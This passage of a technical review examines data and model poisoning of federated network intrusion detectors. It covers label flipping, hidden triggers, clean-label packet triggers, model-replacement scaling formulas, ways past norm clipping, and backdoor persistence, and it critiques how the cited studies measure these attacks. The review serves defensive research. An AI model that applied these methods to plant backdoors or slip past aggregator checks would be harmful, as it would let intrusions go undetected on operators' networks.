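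The vote would give less protection if only one honest client could recognize the intrusion. The other honest client's 100 trees might then vote the same way as the attacker's, and the intrusion would pass by 200 votes to 100. The experiment didn't test this case, since every client had enough hostile traffic to learn the general class of intrusions. For the poisoned forest, the study reports accuracy and F1, a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, but it doesn't break them down by type of intrusion. A very rare intrusion could go undetected every time with almost no effect on either score. The results come from a single run.

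The attacker's own forest did much worse than the combined one. Its accuracy fell to 99.82%, 97.65% and 84.33% as the share of reversed labels rose. The last figure is surprisingly high. If a client reverses 60% of its labels at random, most of them are wrong, and a model trained on them should be wrong more often than right. Perhaps the experiment reversed only the labels of intrusions, and the forest therefore missed most of them. Hostile traffic makes up roughly 20% of the dataset, so a detector that accepted everything would score about 80%, not far below 84.33%.

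Muallem and colleagues propose testing every client's model on a shared set of labelled traffic and using this drop in accuracy to identify the attacker. That would work less well against an attacker who relabels only one class. In the earlier example, a site that relabels its 200 scans out of 10,000 flows would lose about two points of accuracy, roughly as much as the forest lost at the 40% rate. If scans were rarer, the drop could be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between clients.

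Not every federated detector tested on this dataset was as resilient as the forest. *Dependable federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (2023) reports an accuracy of 84.3% under label flipping, which its defence raised to 97.1%. These are also overall figures, so they don't show which intrusions the poisoned model missed.

### Larger losses in IoT federations

In some federations, local servers combine the updates of nearby clients, and the main aggregator then combines the results. Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues (2025), in *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT*, tested label flipping in such a system. Accuracy fell by 10.53% from its normal level of about 95%, even with very few compromised participants.

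Elmahfoud and colleagues measured recall as well as accuracy and found that the damage fell mainly on the classes the attackers had chosen. Lower recall on an intrusion class doesn't always mean that intrusions go undetected, though. A classifier that mistakes scans for password attacks has lower recall on scans but still raises alarms.

The extra layer could help or hurt the attacker, depending on how the main aggregator weights the local servers. Suppose one server has two clients and another has eight. If both servers count equally, each client in the small group has a quarter of the total influence instead of a tenth. Weighting the servers by their number of clients would remove this advantage.

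Attackers can also choose more carefully which labels to flip. *Adapt-LFA* (2025) uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in each parameter would affect its errors, to select the labels that should do the most harm when flipped while attracting little attention. In tests on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CICIoV2024, the method reduced accuracy by 10% for a recurrent network and 13% for a convolutional one, more than ordinary label flipping did. The attack aims to maximise errors in general, and these tests measured overall accuracy, not how well the technique would hide one chosen intrusion.

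### Changing the features instead of the labels

An attacker who controls a site's data can change the traffic records as well as their labels. Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues compared three kinds of data poisoning in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, using a federation of ten clients, one of them compromised. In label flipping, the attacker reversed the labels of randomly chosen benign flows. In feature poisoning, the attacker kept the labels and altered the feature that contributed most to the classifier's decisions. The third attack used VagueGAN, a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce artificial data that another cannot tell from real data. The detector classified flows from two public sources, CIC and UNSW, as benign or malicious, and the aggregator used FedAvg.

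Label flipping had erratic effects. The CIC model's accuracy was 96.80% without an attack. It fell to 4.28% when the attacker poisoned 1% of one client's data, returned to 96.80% at 3%, dropped to 3.20% at 10% and recovered to 92.04% at 25%. On UNSW, poisoning 1% appeared to improve the detector, raising accuracy from 80.27% to 85.54%, while poisoning 2% reduced accuracy to 9.51%.

Flipped labels are very unlikely to have caused these swings. One per cent of one client's data is about 840 flows, out of nearly 840,000 in the federation. Also, 96.80% and 3.20% add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if 96.8% of the test flows belonged to one class and the model put every flow in a single class, sometimes the common one and sometimes the rare one.

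The training losses also suggest that the models learned very little. The clients' average loss on CIC was between 0.64 and 0.75, with or without label flipping, and a model that gives both classes a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693. Nowroozi and colleagues drew the learning rate at random from a range whose maximum was 99 times its minimum, so differences between training runs may explain more of the results than the poisoning does.

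They calculate the "attack success rate" for label flipping by reversing every label in the test set and measuring the model's accuracy against the reversed labels. With two classes, this is the overall error rate, not the share of chosen intrusions that the detector missed. They consider label flipping a failure because an operator would notice such large drops in accuracy. They say the same of VagueGAN, which left accuracy between 12% and 31% across the two datasets.

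Nowroozi and colleagues consider feature poisoning the most dangerous of the three attacks because accuracy and attack success both stayed high in most runs. With 1% of the client's CIC data poisoned, accuracy was 96.42% and attack success was 96.28%. But they calculated success differently for this attack, by giving test flows of each class a feature value typical of the other class, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the labels. If the labels stayed correct, a high "success" rate means the detector still classified the altered flows correctly. Accuracy and success stayed within about 3.4 points of each other in all 13 runs, even when accuracy fell to 47%, as one would expect if altering the feature had little effect on the detector's classifications.

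## How does a hidden trigger let chosen intrusions through?

If an attacker relabels every port scan as benign, the attacker's model updates conflict with those of every honest client that has recorded port scans. A trigger avoids most of this conflict because the attacker relabels only scans that contain a pattern almost never found in other traffic.

### Why honest data seldom contradict a trigger

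The simplified model of label flipping needs only one addition to show this. Suppose the detector gives a port scan a score of 4, which corresponds to a 98% probability that the scan is hostile. It also has an input for the pattern, which is 1 if a flow contains the pattern and 0 if it doesn't:

score = 4 + v × pattern

The weight v starts at 0. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a flow without the pattern leaves v unchanged, whatever its label. In a federation of ten clients with one attacker, only the attacker's flows change v. Each round they lower it by p, the model's current probability that a triggered scan is hostile, and averaging reduces that decrease to p/10.

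The steps are small, but they add up because no honest client's update reverses them. After about 50 rounds, v reaches −4, p falls to 0.5, and triggered scans begin to pass. Ordinary scans still score 4. Plain label flipping by one attacker, against nine honest clients that hold scans, would have left p at 0.9.

A real attacker's flows also contain the usual features of a scan, so training on them makes the detector slightly more tolerant of all scans. Honest clients correct this added tolerance, but they can correct the pattern's weight, v, only if they hold intrusions that happen to contain the pattern. If they hold benign traffic that contains it, their accurate labels push v down further and help the attacker.

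In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) built a trigger from the time-to-live (TTL), a number in each packet that routers count down so that packets can't circulate forever. The TTL rarely varies within a flow. It did so in only 7 of more than 2 million flows in the UNSW-NB15 dataset and 965 of more than 2.3 million in CIC-IDS-2017. The trigger changed the TTL of a flow's first packet by one. A neural network and a random forest, both trained centrally, classified 99.8% to 100% of intrusions with the trigger as normal, while their overall accuracy was at least 98.9%.

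The random forest also gave some indication of where the backdoor was. Bachl and colleagues pruned its decision trees, removing the end points that clean traffic rarely or never reached. On UNSW-NB15, this eliminated the backdoor and hardly affected accuracy. On CIC-IDS-2017, about 30% of triggered intrusions still got through, which the researchers attribute to ordinary flows in that dataset that also have a varying TTL.

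### Patterns in a table and patterns in packets

In many trigger experiments, researchers don't modify packets. They take a table with one row per flow and one column per feature, and write the trigger into a column. This can create a row that no network could produce. For example, a flow of 10 packets in 2 seconds has a rate of 5 packets per second, so writing 500 into the rate column contradicts the row's packet count and duration.

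An attacker on a real network can only send packets, from which the detector's software calculates the features. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, describe this as the gap between "feature space" and "problem space". They also assume the attacker can add traffic but can't remove or modify what is already there.

In a federation, the gap matters more for the intrusion than for the poisoning. A client that controls its own training data could fill its table with rows that no real traffic could produce, and the aggregator would never see them. But the later intrusion has to pass through the victim's software, so real packets must produce the trigger. The intrusion must also still work as an attack, and a flood that slows down to imitate a benign packet rate may get past the detector without doing much harm.

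In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) reject direct changes to flow records as unrealistic. Like Bachl and colleagues, they use the TTL, which the sender can set freely. They distinguish replacement triggers, which set a feature to a fixed value, from addition triggers, which add to its existing value. An addition trigger may be easier to produce with real traffic when the feature is a total, such as the number of packets, because the attacker only has to send more.

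Other features depend partly on the machine at the other end, so an attacker can't simply decide how quickly a server replies or how much data it sends back.

### Which features make strong triggers

*A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024) reports federated experiments on this question that Merzouk and three colleagues first published in 2023. They divided UNSW-NB15 into 1,000 parts of 82 flows each. In the main comparison, each run used ten clients, one of them malicious, and gave each client one part. The clients trained a small neural network for 100 rounds. The researchers repeated every setting 100 times.

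The malicious client changed only its data. It set the chosen feature to the highest value in the training set and the label to benign, then trained just as the honest clients did. The success rates below are for the final detector.

| Trigger | Average attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Source TTL (the weakest single feature) | 17.28% |
| One of the other weak features | 38.22% |
| Median over all 196 features | 66.98% |
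| Six weak features together | 99.35% |
| Connection state "CON" (the strongest single feature) | 99.99% |

Accuracy on clean traffic averaged 81.03% across the single-feature triggers, compared with 83.24% without poisoning. Accuracy in the unpoisoned runs had a standard deviation of 2.38 points, so an operator who trained only one model would have trouble noticing the loss.

The source TTL worked poorly as a trigger, although Bachl and colleagues' TTL trigger was near-perfect. The difference probably comes from what the detector learns from honest traffic. Bachl and colleagues noticed that normal and hostile traffic have different TTL values in UNSW-NB15, an accident of how its creators generated the data. Honest clients' data therefore contains plenty of evidence about which TTL values indicate an intrusion, and the highest value may well be typical of intrusions. Bachl and colleagues'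 trigger instead changes the TTL within a flow, and honest data contains almost no evidence about that pattern.

Values that seldom occur in intrusions are at the other end of the ranking. Six network services, including SSH and DHCP, made particularly strong triggers. Each appears in only 4 to 30 intrusions in the dataset, compared with 423 to 18,299 for the other services. The nine honest clients hold 82 flows each, or about 0.9% of the data in total. Even for a service with 30 intrusions, they would together hold an average of only about 0.3 of them, so in most runs they would have no examples that contradict the trigger. Real sites record far more than 82 flows, and a larger federation might contain enough counterexamples to weaken some of these triggers.

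Combining trigger features helps an attacker who has only weak ones to choose from. Merzouk suggests that additional features make it easier for the model to tell poisoned flows from benign ones. This fits the mechanism above, because unpoisoned traffic is much less likely to contain six extreme values at once than any one of them. But some of the weak features would be hard to set in practice, such as the TCP window that the destination announces, which the machine under attack normally chooses.

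Several malicious clients could also split a trigger among themselves. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, found that the advantage of this in federated image classifiers came mainly from the additional attackers.

### What an unpoisoned detector does with the trigger

The most important result in Merzouk's experiments may be a control. When the researchers trained detectors with no malicious client and gave test intrusions the connection state "CON", more than 64% of the intrusions still evaded detection. With the poisoned detector, 99.99% did, so poisoning added at most about 36 percentage points to the evasion rate.

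Poisoning still made a large difference to reliability, since it let through nearly all of the intrusions that a clean detector would have caught. But a success rate by itself can't separate the two effects. That requires testing the same triggered intrusions on both detectors:

effect of the backdoor = share accepted by the poisoned detector − share accepted by a clean detector

This comparison needs more than a clean detector's ordinary miss rate, which only measures how often intrusions pass without the trigger. The trigger can disguise an intrusion even from a detector with no backdoor.

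Without this control, the ranking of trigger features is hard to interpret, because poisoning could account for nearly all of a feature's 67% success rate or almost none of it. For example, a clean detector may already have learned from honest data that the rare services usually indicate benign traffic.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report similar backdoors in a detector trained centrally on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attack succeeded with as little as 0.001% of the training data poisoned, or ten flows per million. Features that measure the time between packets made stronger triggers than packet-rate features.

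However, clean models were often very sensitive to a change in a single feature too. In one test, Spelter and colleagues searched a poisoned detector for the smallest change to each feature that would make about 80% of intrusions look benign. Twenty other features needed a smaller change than the one they had poisoned. The poisoned feature stood out only when they compared the detector with one trained on data they trusted.

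A second weakness of Merzouk's strongest trigger is that real traffic may be unable to carry it. The thesis describes four ways an altered flow can be invalid: a value can be out of range, a yes-or-no feature can hold some other value, a flow can belong to two categories at once, or two features can be inconsistent with each other. The trigger design avoids the first three by using values that occur in the data and clearing any competing category. It doesn't ensure that those values are consistent with the flow's other features.

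Merzouk warns about using connection state, protocol and service as triggers. Other features depend on them, and changing them could alter the traffic so much that the intrusion no longer works. These three features also influence the detector most. For a later experiment on the number of clients, the researchers avoided all three and used the rate at which the destination sends data, which is a more plausible trigger but still depends on the destination.

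### How the association develops over 100 rounds

The success rate didn't rise steadily during training. From the tests with weak features, Merzouk proposes five phases:

1. At the very start, the success rate is high. The model knows little about traffic, and the trigger offers it a simple rule to learn.
2. Up to about round 20, the rate falls as the honest clients teach the model about real intrusions.
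3. From round 20 to 40, it rises again as the model learns the backdoor.
4. From round 40 to 60, it levels off while accuracy on clean traffic improves.
5. From round 60 to 100, it rises by an amount that depends on the number of trigger features.

Merzouk presents this as a hypothesis, and the first phase may have a simpler explanation. A model that has barely begun training may miss many intrusions whether or not they contain a trigger, so the early peak may have little to do with poisoning. The later rise is more consistent with a planted association that builds up over many rounds. Even the strongest trigger needed about 80 rounds to reach 99.99%.

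How dangerous a trigger appears therefore depends on the number of training rounds before the test. A test that stopped at round 20 would measure a weak trigger when it is close to its least effective. Merzouk expects attackers to wait until the trigger becomes more effective after round 60. Someone checking a detector for backdoors should test it more than once, particularly if the federation keeps retraining the model.

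### Triggers fitted to the detector

Merzouk's attacker uses the same fixed value throughout. *Genetic Algorithm-Based Dynamic Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning-Based Network Traffic Classification* (Nazzal, Aljaafari and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a search procedure, GABAttack, to choose both the features and their values. The search starts with a set of candidate triggers, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats. It favours triggers with a high success rate and a small effect on accuracy. Each malicious client runs the search on its own data and ends up with its own trigger.

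The attack began in the fourth round of federated training and succeeded about 99.98% of the time in that round, then 98.73% and 98.20% in the next two. The conditions favoured the attack, since all clients had similar data and each malicious client could poison up to half of its own. The share of clients that were compromised is unclear, because the text gives 10% while the captions to the results give 20% and 50%.

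The model in these tests sorted network flows into types such as web, mail and database traffic, with intrusions as one class among several. An attack counted as successful if the model assigned a triggered flow to whichever class the attacker had chosen, so the reported success rates don't show how many intrusions would have passed as benign.

GABAttack's speed is another reason for caution, since it reached in one round the level that Merzouk's strongest trigger took tens of rounds to reach. A larger compromised share might explain some of the difference. But a search for trigger values that produce the attacker's chosen class may also find values that would fool the model without any poisoning. Nazzal and colleagues would have to test the finished triggers on a clean model to find out.

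The size of the change matters as well as its position. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, added a fixed amount to several features of each flow in a federation of ten clients. They first rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, so a shift of 2 appears to mean two standard deviations. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with no defence, the attack success rate was 40% for a shift of 0.5 and close to 100% for shifts of 2 or more. With a single malicious client, a shift of 1 gave an average success rate of 84% over six runs.

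A larger shift is easier for the detector to learn because it takes the flow further from anything in the honest clients' data. It could also fool a clean detector, and an operator would be more likely to notice it. Tusar and Sazid's malicious clients manipulated their updates as well as their data, so the results don't isolate the effect of the trigger.

Tusar and Sazid's results also varied between datasets. On NF-ToN-IoT, even a large trigger succeeded only 33% of the time with no defence in place. They attribute this to a weak classifier, and a detector that learns ordinary traffic badly may well learn a backdoor badly too.

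### Triggers made of real traffic

Severi and colleagues wanted triggers that software on a real network could produce. Their main detector groups each internal machine's connections into 30-second windows and calculates statistics such as the number of connections and the total bytes sent. The attacker runs software on a machine inside the network to make extra connections during otherwise benign activity. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because the network's owner labels the window as benign and the attacker never changes the label.

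The extra connections come from recordings of a botnet, a group of infected machines under one attacker's control. The attacker estimates which features influence the detector most, then looks for a run of botnet connections with high values for those features. The detector is trained on windows that contain these connections and are labeled benign, so it learns to treat windows that contain them as benign. Later, infected machines make the same extra connections alongside their hostile traffic.

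The term "clean" is a little generous here because a careful analyst who saw botnet connections in a window might not call that window benign, even though the attacker hasn't changed any labels.

On traffic from the Neris botnet in the CTU-13 dataset, the attack success rate against a model made of decision trees was up to 70% with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, and 95% with 1%. The same type of trigger was less effective against a neural network, with a success rate of about 70%. When an autoencoder, another neural network, calculated the features, the success rate was 6.6% with 1% of the data poisoned and 63.4% with 10%. The trigger in those tests was large, making up 50 connections in each block of 100.

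Severi and colleagues counted only intrusions that a clean detector had caught before they added the trigger. This excludes ordinary misses, but not cases where the trigger would make a clean detector miss the intrusion. Such cases are probably rare here, because adding botnet connections should make a clean detector more likely to flag an intrusion. Their results are therefore stronger evidence of a real backdoor than a high success rate with a benign-looking trigger would be.

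In one version of the attack, a statistical model generates the trigger's connections so that they blend in with normal traffic, but Severi and colleagues acknowledge that some of these connections might be impossible under the rules of TCP.

*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) works with individual packets. The attacker controls one device and adds short bursts of packets to recordings of its benign traffic, again without changing the labels. These bursts alter the statistics that the detector calculates, such as average packet size and variation in timing. During the real intrusion, the attacker adds similar bursts to the hostile traffic but leaves the original packets unchanged, so the intrusion should still work.

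With 2% of the training data modified, the attack success rate ranged from 72% to 98% in 11 of the 12 tests, which covered industrial control systems and IoT devices. The exception was Mirai, at 39%. Chathoth and Lee suggest that each device in the Mirai data contributed too few packets, and they found that sending the trigger packets closer together raised the success rate. Adding more trigger packets also raised it, probably because they changed the statistics more.

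Chathoth and Lee say that poisoning 1% of the data or less is enough, but these main results are for 2%, and a comparison of several neural networks used 10%. They also compare the trigger with label flipping, which needed false labels on 15% to 80% of the training data. That comparison is uneven because they required label flipping to reach 100% success but accepted lower rates for the trigger. However, label flipping lets the attacker hide intrusions without adding anything to them.

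Chathoth and Lee show that the poisoned detector still recognised intrusions that lacked the trigger. They don't report how a clean detector handled intrusions that contained it, and the extra packets could make hostile traffic look more normal even without poisoning. They also edited recorded traffic and wrote both sides of each exchange. On a live network, another machine would have to send the expected replies.

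### Would a packet trigger survive in a federation?

The federated studies all insert their triggers by editing a feature table. Every study with a more realistic trigger trains one central model instead. *PCAP-Backdoor* lists federated learning among its keywords, but its experiments don't use it.

| Study | Training | Where the trigger is | Attacker changes labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merzouk | Federated | Feature table | Yes |
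| Nazzal and colleagues | Federated | Feature table | Yes |
| Tusar and Sazid | Federated | Feature table | Yes |
| Bachl and colleagues | Central | TTL of the first packet | Yes |
| Høyheim and colleagues | Central | TTL values in flow records | Yes |
| Severi and colleagues | Central | Added connections | No |
| Chathoth and Lee | Central | Added packets | No |

A clean-label trigger would suit an attacker who controls only an IoT device behind an honest gateway and so can't change any labels. If the gateway labels the device's everyday traffic as benign, the attacker can add the trigger to that traffic and leave the labelling to the gateway.

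Averaging would dilute the poison. If one of ten equally sized sites has the trigger in 2% of its data, only 0.2% of the federation's data contains it. In the simplified model, this dilution slows the backdoor but does not stop it, provided that no honest client holds intrusions containing the same pattern.

That condition may be difficult to meet with these triggers. Severi and colleagues build their triggers from botnet connections, which any honest client that has recorded the same botnet will label as hostile. Some of Chathoth and Lee's bursts consist of a connection request followed by a refusal, a pattern that port scans often produce too. In a federation where many sites have recorded scans, those sites' correct labels could counteract the trigger much as they counteract label flipping.

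A TTL that changes within a flow should be easier to use as a trigger, since it is rare in the datasets and real packets can easily carry it. But it works only if the detector uses features based on the TTL. DÏoT, for example, doesn't include the TTL among the seven characteristics it records for each packet.

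## What does an attacker gain by altering the model update itself?

Merzouk's strongest trigger took about 80 rounds to become reliable, with the malicious client's update making up a tenth of the average in each round. An attacker who controls the client's software as well as its data can compensate for that low weight by sending a larger update.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of attack and named it model poisoning. The attacker in the paper controls the training and can also edit the trained model's parameters before sending them and change tactics from one round to the next.

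### Replacing the global model

Suppose the global model has parameters G, and the attacker has trained a version X that contains the backdoor and otherwise works normally. The attacker wants the next global model to be X. With n equally weighted clients, the aggregator computes

new model = G + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

where each u is one client's update. If a single client is malicious and the honest updates add up to roughly zero, the new model is about G + u/n. Setting that equal to X gives the update the attacker must send:

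u = n × (X − G)

If k malicious clients take part, they can share the work, and each sends

u = (n / k) × (X − G)

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. Suppose the attacker wants to move a parameter from 0.50 to 0.52. One malicious client among 100 must send an update of 100 × 0.02 = 2.00, which averaging reduces to 0.02. Two malicious clients among ten need to scale the change by only 5, so each sends 0.10, and the average is again (0.10 + 0.10) / 10 = 0.02.

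The factor changes if the aggregator doesn't take a plain average. Some aggregators multiply the average by a server learning rate η, which makes the factor n / (ηk). If the aggregator weights clients by their data, the factor is one divided by the attacker's share of the weight. Client C in the first example of FedAvg had a tenth of the data, so it would need a factor of 10. If it claimed to have 9,000 examples, it would need a factor of only 2.

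The derivation also depends on the honest updates nearly cancelling. If they don't, the new model is X plus whatever the honest clients contribute. If the 99 honest updates in the example average +0.01, the parameter ends up at 0.5299 instead of 0.52. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expect this error to be small late in training, when each update mostly reflects quirks of that client's data. Early on, the clients are all learning the same basic patterns, so their updates are similar and can overwrite the backdoor.

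They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients of which ten took part in each round. The backdoor made the model classify cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds. A single malicious update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% immediately, without affecting accuracy on other images. Poisoning only the data failed to plant the backdoor in one round. (The scaling factor was 100 although only ten clients took part, because this aggregator still divided by 100.)

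The attacker doesn't need to know the exact factor. In a second set of tests, on a next-word prediction model, smaller factors still worked well and larger ones did not break the model. An attacker could therefore raise the factor a little each round and check the resulting global model.

### Why a scaled update stands out

Scaling an update by 100 multiplies its length (the square root of the sum of its squared components) by 100, so an aggregator that measures lengths can reject or clip it. If the unscaled update X − G is about as long as an honest update, clipping shrinks the scaled update back to X − G, and averaging then leaves a hundredth of the intended change.

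*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an attack that scaled its updates by 10, tested on CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against plain averaging and 10.31% of the time against clipping, which is about what chance would give with ten classes.

However, an aggregator can check an update's length only if it can see that update. Some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the combined update but not the individual ones. This protects clients' privacy, but it also prevents the aggregator from noticing that one update is enormous or tracing it to its sender.

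Uneven data also makes smaller manipulations hard to spot. In *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one of 100 clients trained on CIFAR-10 images with a trigger. Its updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients, and the aggregator's checks tended to misclassify honest clients whose updates were long and variable. This client hadn't scaled its updates, so the result doesn't show that uneven data would hide model replacement.

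### Staying close to honest updates

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' answer to such checks is to include them in the attacker's training objective:

objective = α × prediction error + (1 − α) × penalty for looking unusual

The prediction error covers both ordinary inputs and the backdoor. The penalty might be the distance from the global model or another quantity the aggregator measures, and α sets the balance between the prediction error and the penalty. If the aggregator checks only the update's length, a simpler method is to train the backdoor first and then scale the update up to the longest length that would pass.

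If the aggregator limits every update to length S, k malicious clients among n can together move the global model by at most kS/n in a round. One malicious client among 100 can move it by at most S/100, so the attacker needs many rounds, more clients or a backdoor that requires only a small change to the model.

The size of the update an attacker needs depends on what the model already learns from honest data. In the word-prediction tests, making the model complete a particular sentence with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" just before the blank halved the length to 26.7. Choosing the rarer ending "palatable" instead of "delicious" raised it to 89.5. A rare context helps the attacker for much the same reason that a rare traffic pattern makes a good trigger.

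On the intrusion dataset CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Tusar and Sazid compared an ordinary attacker with one who penalised any change in how the model internally represents clean traffic. They tested both against FedAvg and two defences, FLTrust and their own RepGuard. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as one the aggregator computes from trusted data. RepGuard compares how the clients' models internally represent that same data.

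| Aggregation | Success rate, ordinary attacker | Success rate, attacker who stays close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 84% | 79% |
| FLTrust | 58% | 45% |
| RepGuard | 40% | 39% |

Staying close to honest representations didn't measurably help the attacker, even against RepGuard, the defence it was meant to evade. The success rate against RepGuard stayed between 39% and 44% as the penalty grew 40-fold. Tusar and Sazid suggest that matching honest representations conflicts with planting the backdoor. The averages come from six runs, with standard deviations of 9 to 29 percentage points, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. This attacker matched representations rather than the length or direction of the update, and didn't use model replacement. Nguyen and colleagues included IoT intrusion detection in their tests of FLAME, a defence against both scaled and constrained updates.

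### Dividing the attack among clients

Several malicious clients can split one update among themselves, as in the formula with n/k. They can also split the trigger in a distributed backdoor attack, where each client trains on one part of the pattern and the attacker later presents the whole pattern to the global model. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) tested this on images of digits and clothing by cutting a 10 × 10-pixel white square into four smaller squares.

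Each client's model then has less to learn, so its update should look less abnormal. However, *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that these attacks often need more poisoned data or more rounds because each client's signal is weaker.

Some versions also need many more clients. The full combination attack assigns each client a different combination of trigger parts, using every combination except the empty one and the complete trigger. Four parts require 2⁴ − 2 = 14 clients, and nine parts require 510. In *SADBA*, Feng, Lai and colleagues designed an image attack that spreads the combinations evenly over however many clients the attacker has. They report cutting the minimum number of clients by up to 98.2% for a nine-part trigger, which is the reduction from 510 to nine.

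The term "distributed" also covers attacks that don't split a trigger among clients. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found that some attackers share one complete trigger and coordinate only their updates, while others give each client a separate trigger with its own target. A success rate for a "distributed" attack therefore isn't necessarily evidence about split triggers.

The closest equivalent in traffic might be for one client to poison packet lengths and another to poison the timing between packets. Merzouk's six weak features together reached 99.35%, which suggests that a detector can learn a combination, but one client held all six. If they were split, each client would also train on a weaker pattern, which honest clients' data are more likely to contradict.

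### What happens after the attackers leave

In the simplified trigger model, if the attacker leaves after pushing the weight v down to −4 and no honest client records the trigger pattern, v stays at −4 indefinitely. A real neural network uses the same parameters for many kinds of traffic, so honest training gradually disturbs the backdoor even if no honest client records the trigger.

Attackers can make a backdoor last longer by placing it in parameters that honest training seldom changes. In an attack called Neurotoxin, the malicious client leaves alone the parameters with the largest gradients, which other clients are most likely to overwrite. In *FL-CLEANER*, the client could change the remaining 95%. Sometimes the model's structure also protects the backdoor. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction model, 94% of the parameters described individual words, and of these, a client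 updated only the ones for words in its own data. Honest updates therefore left a backdoor that used a rare sentence mostly intact.

Word-prediction backdoors faded quickly if the attacker planted them very early in training, but tended to last if planted once the model was converging. In image models, the backdoor's success rate fell after the single malicious update, then rose again without further action by the attacker. An operator who tested the model only during the dip might conclude that honest training had removed the backdoor.

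Wang and colleagues' 2025 study has some of the strongest evidence for backdoor persistence. Their attacker keeps adjusting the trigger to maximise the difference between the model's outputs for the same image with and without it. This is meant to keep honest training on ordinary images from affecting the backdoor. In a CIFAR-10 test with FLAME as the defence, malicious clients took part for 400 rounds and then left. The attack's success rate stayed high "for over 1000 communication rounds", though it's unclear whether that count starts when they left. Two older attacks, BadNets and Neurotoxin, gradually lost effectiveness.

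The comparison with the older attacks needs some caution. BadNets, which adds a fixed pattern and doesn't alter the update, had a success rate of only 9.27% against FLAME elsewhere in the study, so its backdoor may have been weak from the start. Wang and colleagues describe their version of Neurotoxin as updating only the top 5% of parameters, which seems to be the reverse of its design. If that description is accurate, the comparison is unfair to Neurotoxin. They also don't report how a clean model responds to the fitted trigger, so some of the apparent persistence could come from the trigger itself.

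In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker much less opportunity. The attacker controlled one client, and the aggregator drew 10% of clients in each of 50 rounds, so that client could expect to take part about five times. The attack success rate was 70% to 100% in most settings, across 12 defences and two image datasets, and they also report that the backdoor lasted a long time.

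A backdoor could fade sooner if another attacker plants one too. Li and colleagues found that, in image models, planting a second, different backdoor strongly suppressed the first. Their defence uses this effect by having the aggregator plant a harmless pattern of its own and check which clients' training erases it.

The tests on intrusion data provide little evidence of how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker stops. Merzouk's malicious client took part in all 100 rounds, and Tusar and Sazid's main training runs lasted only three or five rounds. A detector that keeps retraining on changing networks might lose a backdoor sooner than an image model that trains on a fixed dataset. New devices or firmware could make many honest clients' updates agree again, as they do early in training. But those updates might not remove the backdoor if its trigger never appears in honest traffic.

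### Who could control the client's software?

Merzouk and three colleagues excluded scaled and constrained updates from their experiments. They argue that such attacks require full administrative access to the client and a way past checks on the software's digital signature. This is especially difficult if the software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor. They therefore consider data poisoning more realistic. *WeiDetect* (2025), a defence for federated intrusion detectors, assumes a similar attacker: an insider who can alter traffic data and observe the global model, but can't interfere with training or edit parameters.

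To carry out model replacement, an attacker needs only a rough idea of how much weight the aggregator gives each client, and can estimate that weight by trial and error. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also calls model replacement unrealistic, partly because it overstates this requirement as precise control over aggregation.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that existing frameworks don't verify that clients have trained correctly and that, with thousands of devices, an attacker will control some of them. *FLAME* also allows the attacker full control of clients in its threat model. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) describes control of the data alone and control of the training program as equally established assumptions.

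Much of this disagreement depends on who the attacker is. A criminal who breaks into a home gateway may well struggle to get administrative access and defeat the signature checks. But a company that joins a federation in bad faith already administers its own server, so it can switch off a signature check that runs there or send the aggregator a different update. To rule this out, the aggregator needs proof from the client's hardware that the approved program produced the update.

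Such proof is technically possible. *ExclaveFL* (2024) describes a platform in which protected hardware signs statements about each training task that an auditor can check later. The platform added less than 9% overhead in tests. Cheap home gateways may not have suitable hardware, though, and a signed statement that the right program ran doesn't show that the traffic or its labels were genuine.

Protected software would stop a client from scaling its update, but it might not stop an attack like Qin and colleagues'. Their client poisons its data in the standard way and gets much of its advantage from a trigger fitted to the global model, which every client receives. An attacker could work out the trigger on another computer and add it to the training data without changing the client's software.

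## How many clients must collude?

An attacker who can't enlarge an update can poison more clients instead. Merzouk and three colleagues tested how many it takes by extending their trigger experiments, with 82 flows per client, to federations of 10 to 500 clients. Up to 200 of the clients were malicious, and all of those used the same trigger, the rate at which the destination sends data. After 100 rounds, the average attack success rates were:

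| Malicious share | 20 clients in total | 500 clients in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 62.93% | 65.03% |
| 20% | 96.06% | 99.97% |

Two attackers among 20 clients did about as well as 50 among 500, so success followed the share of malicious clients rather than their number. The shares are close to those in the DÏoT attack, where Nguyen and colleagues reached 100% success when 20% of the gateways had infected devices behind them, but not when the figure was 5%.

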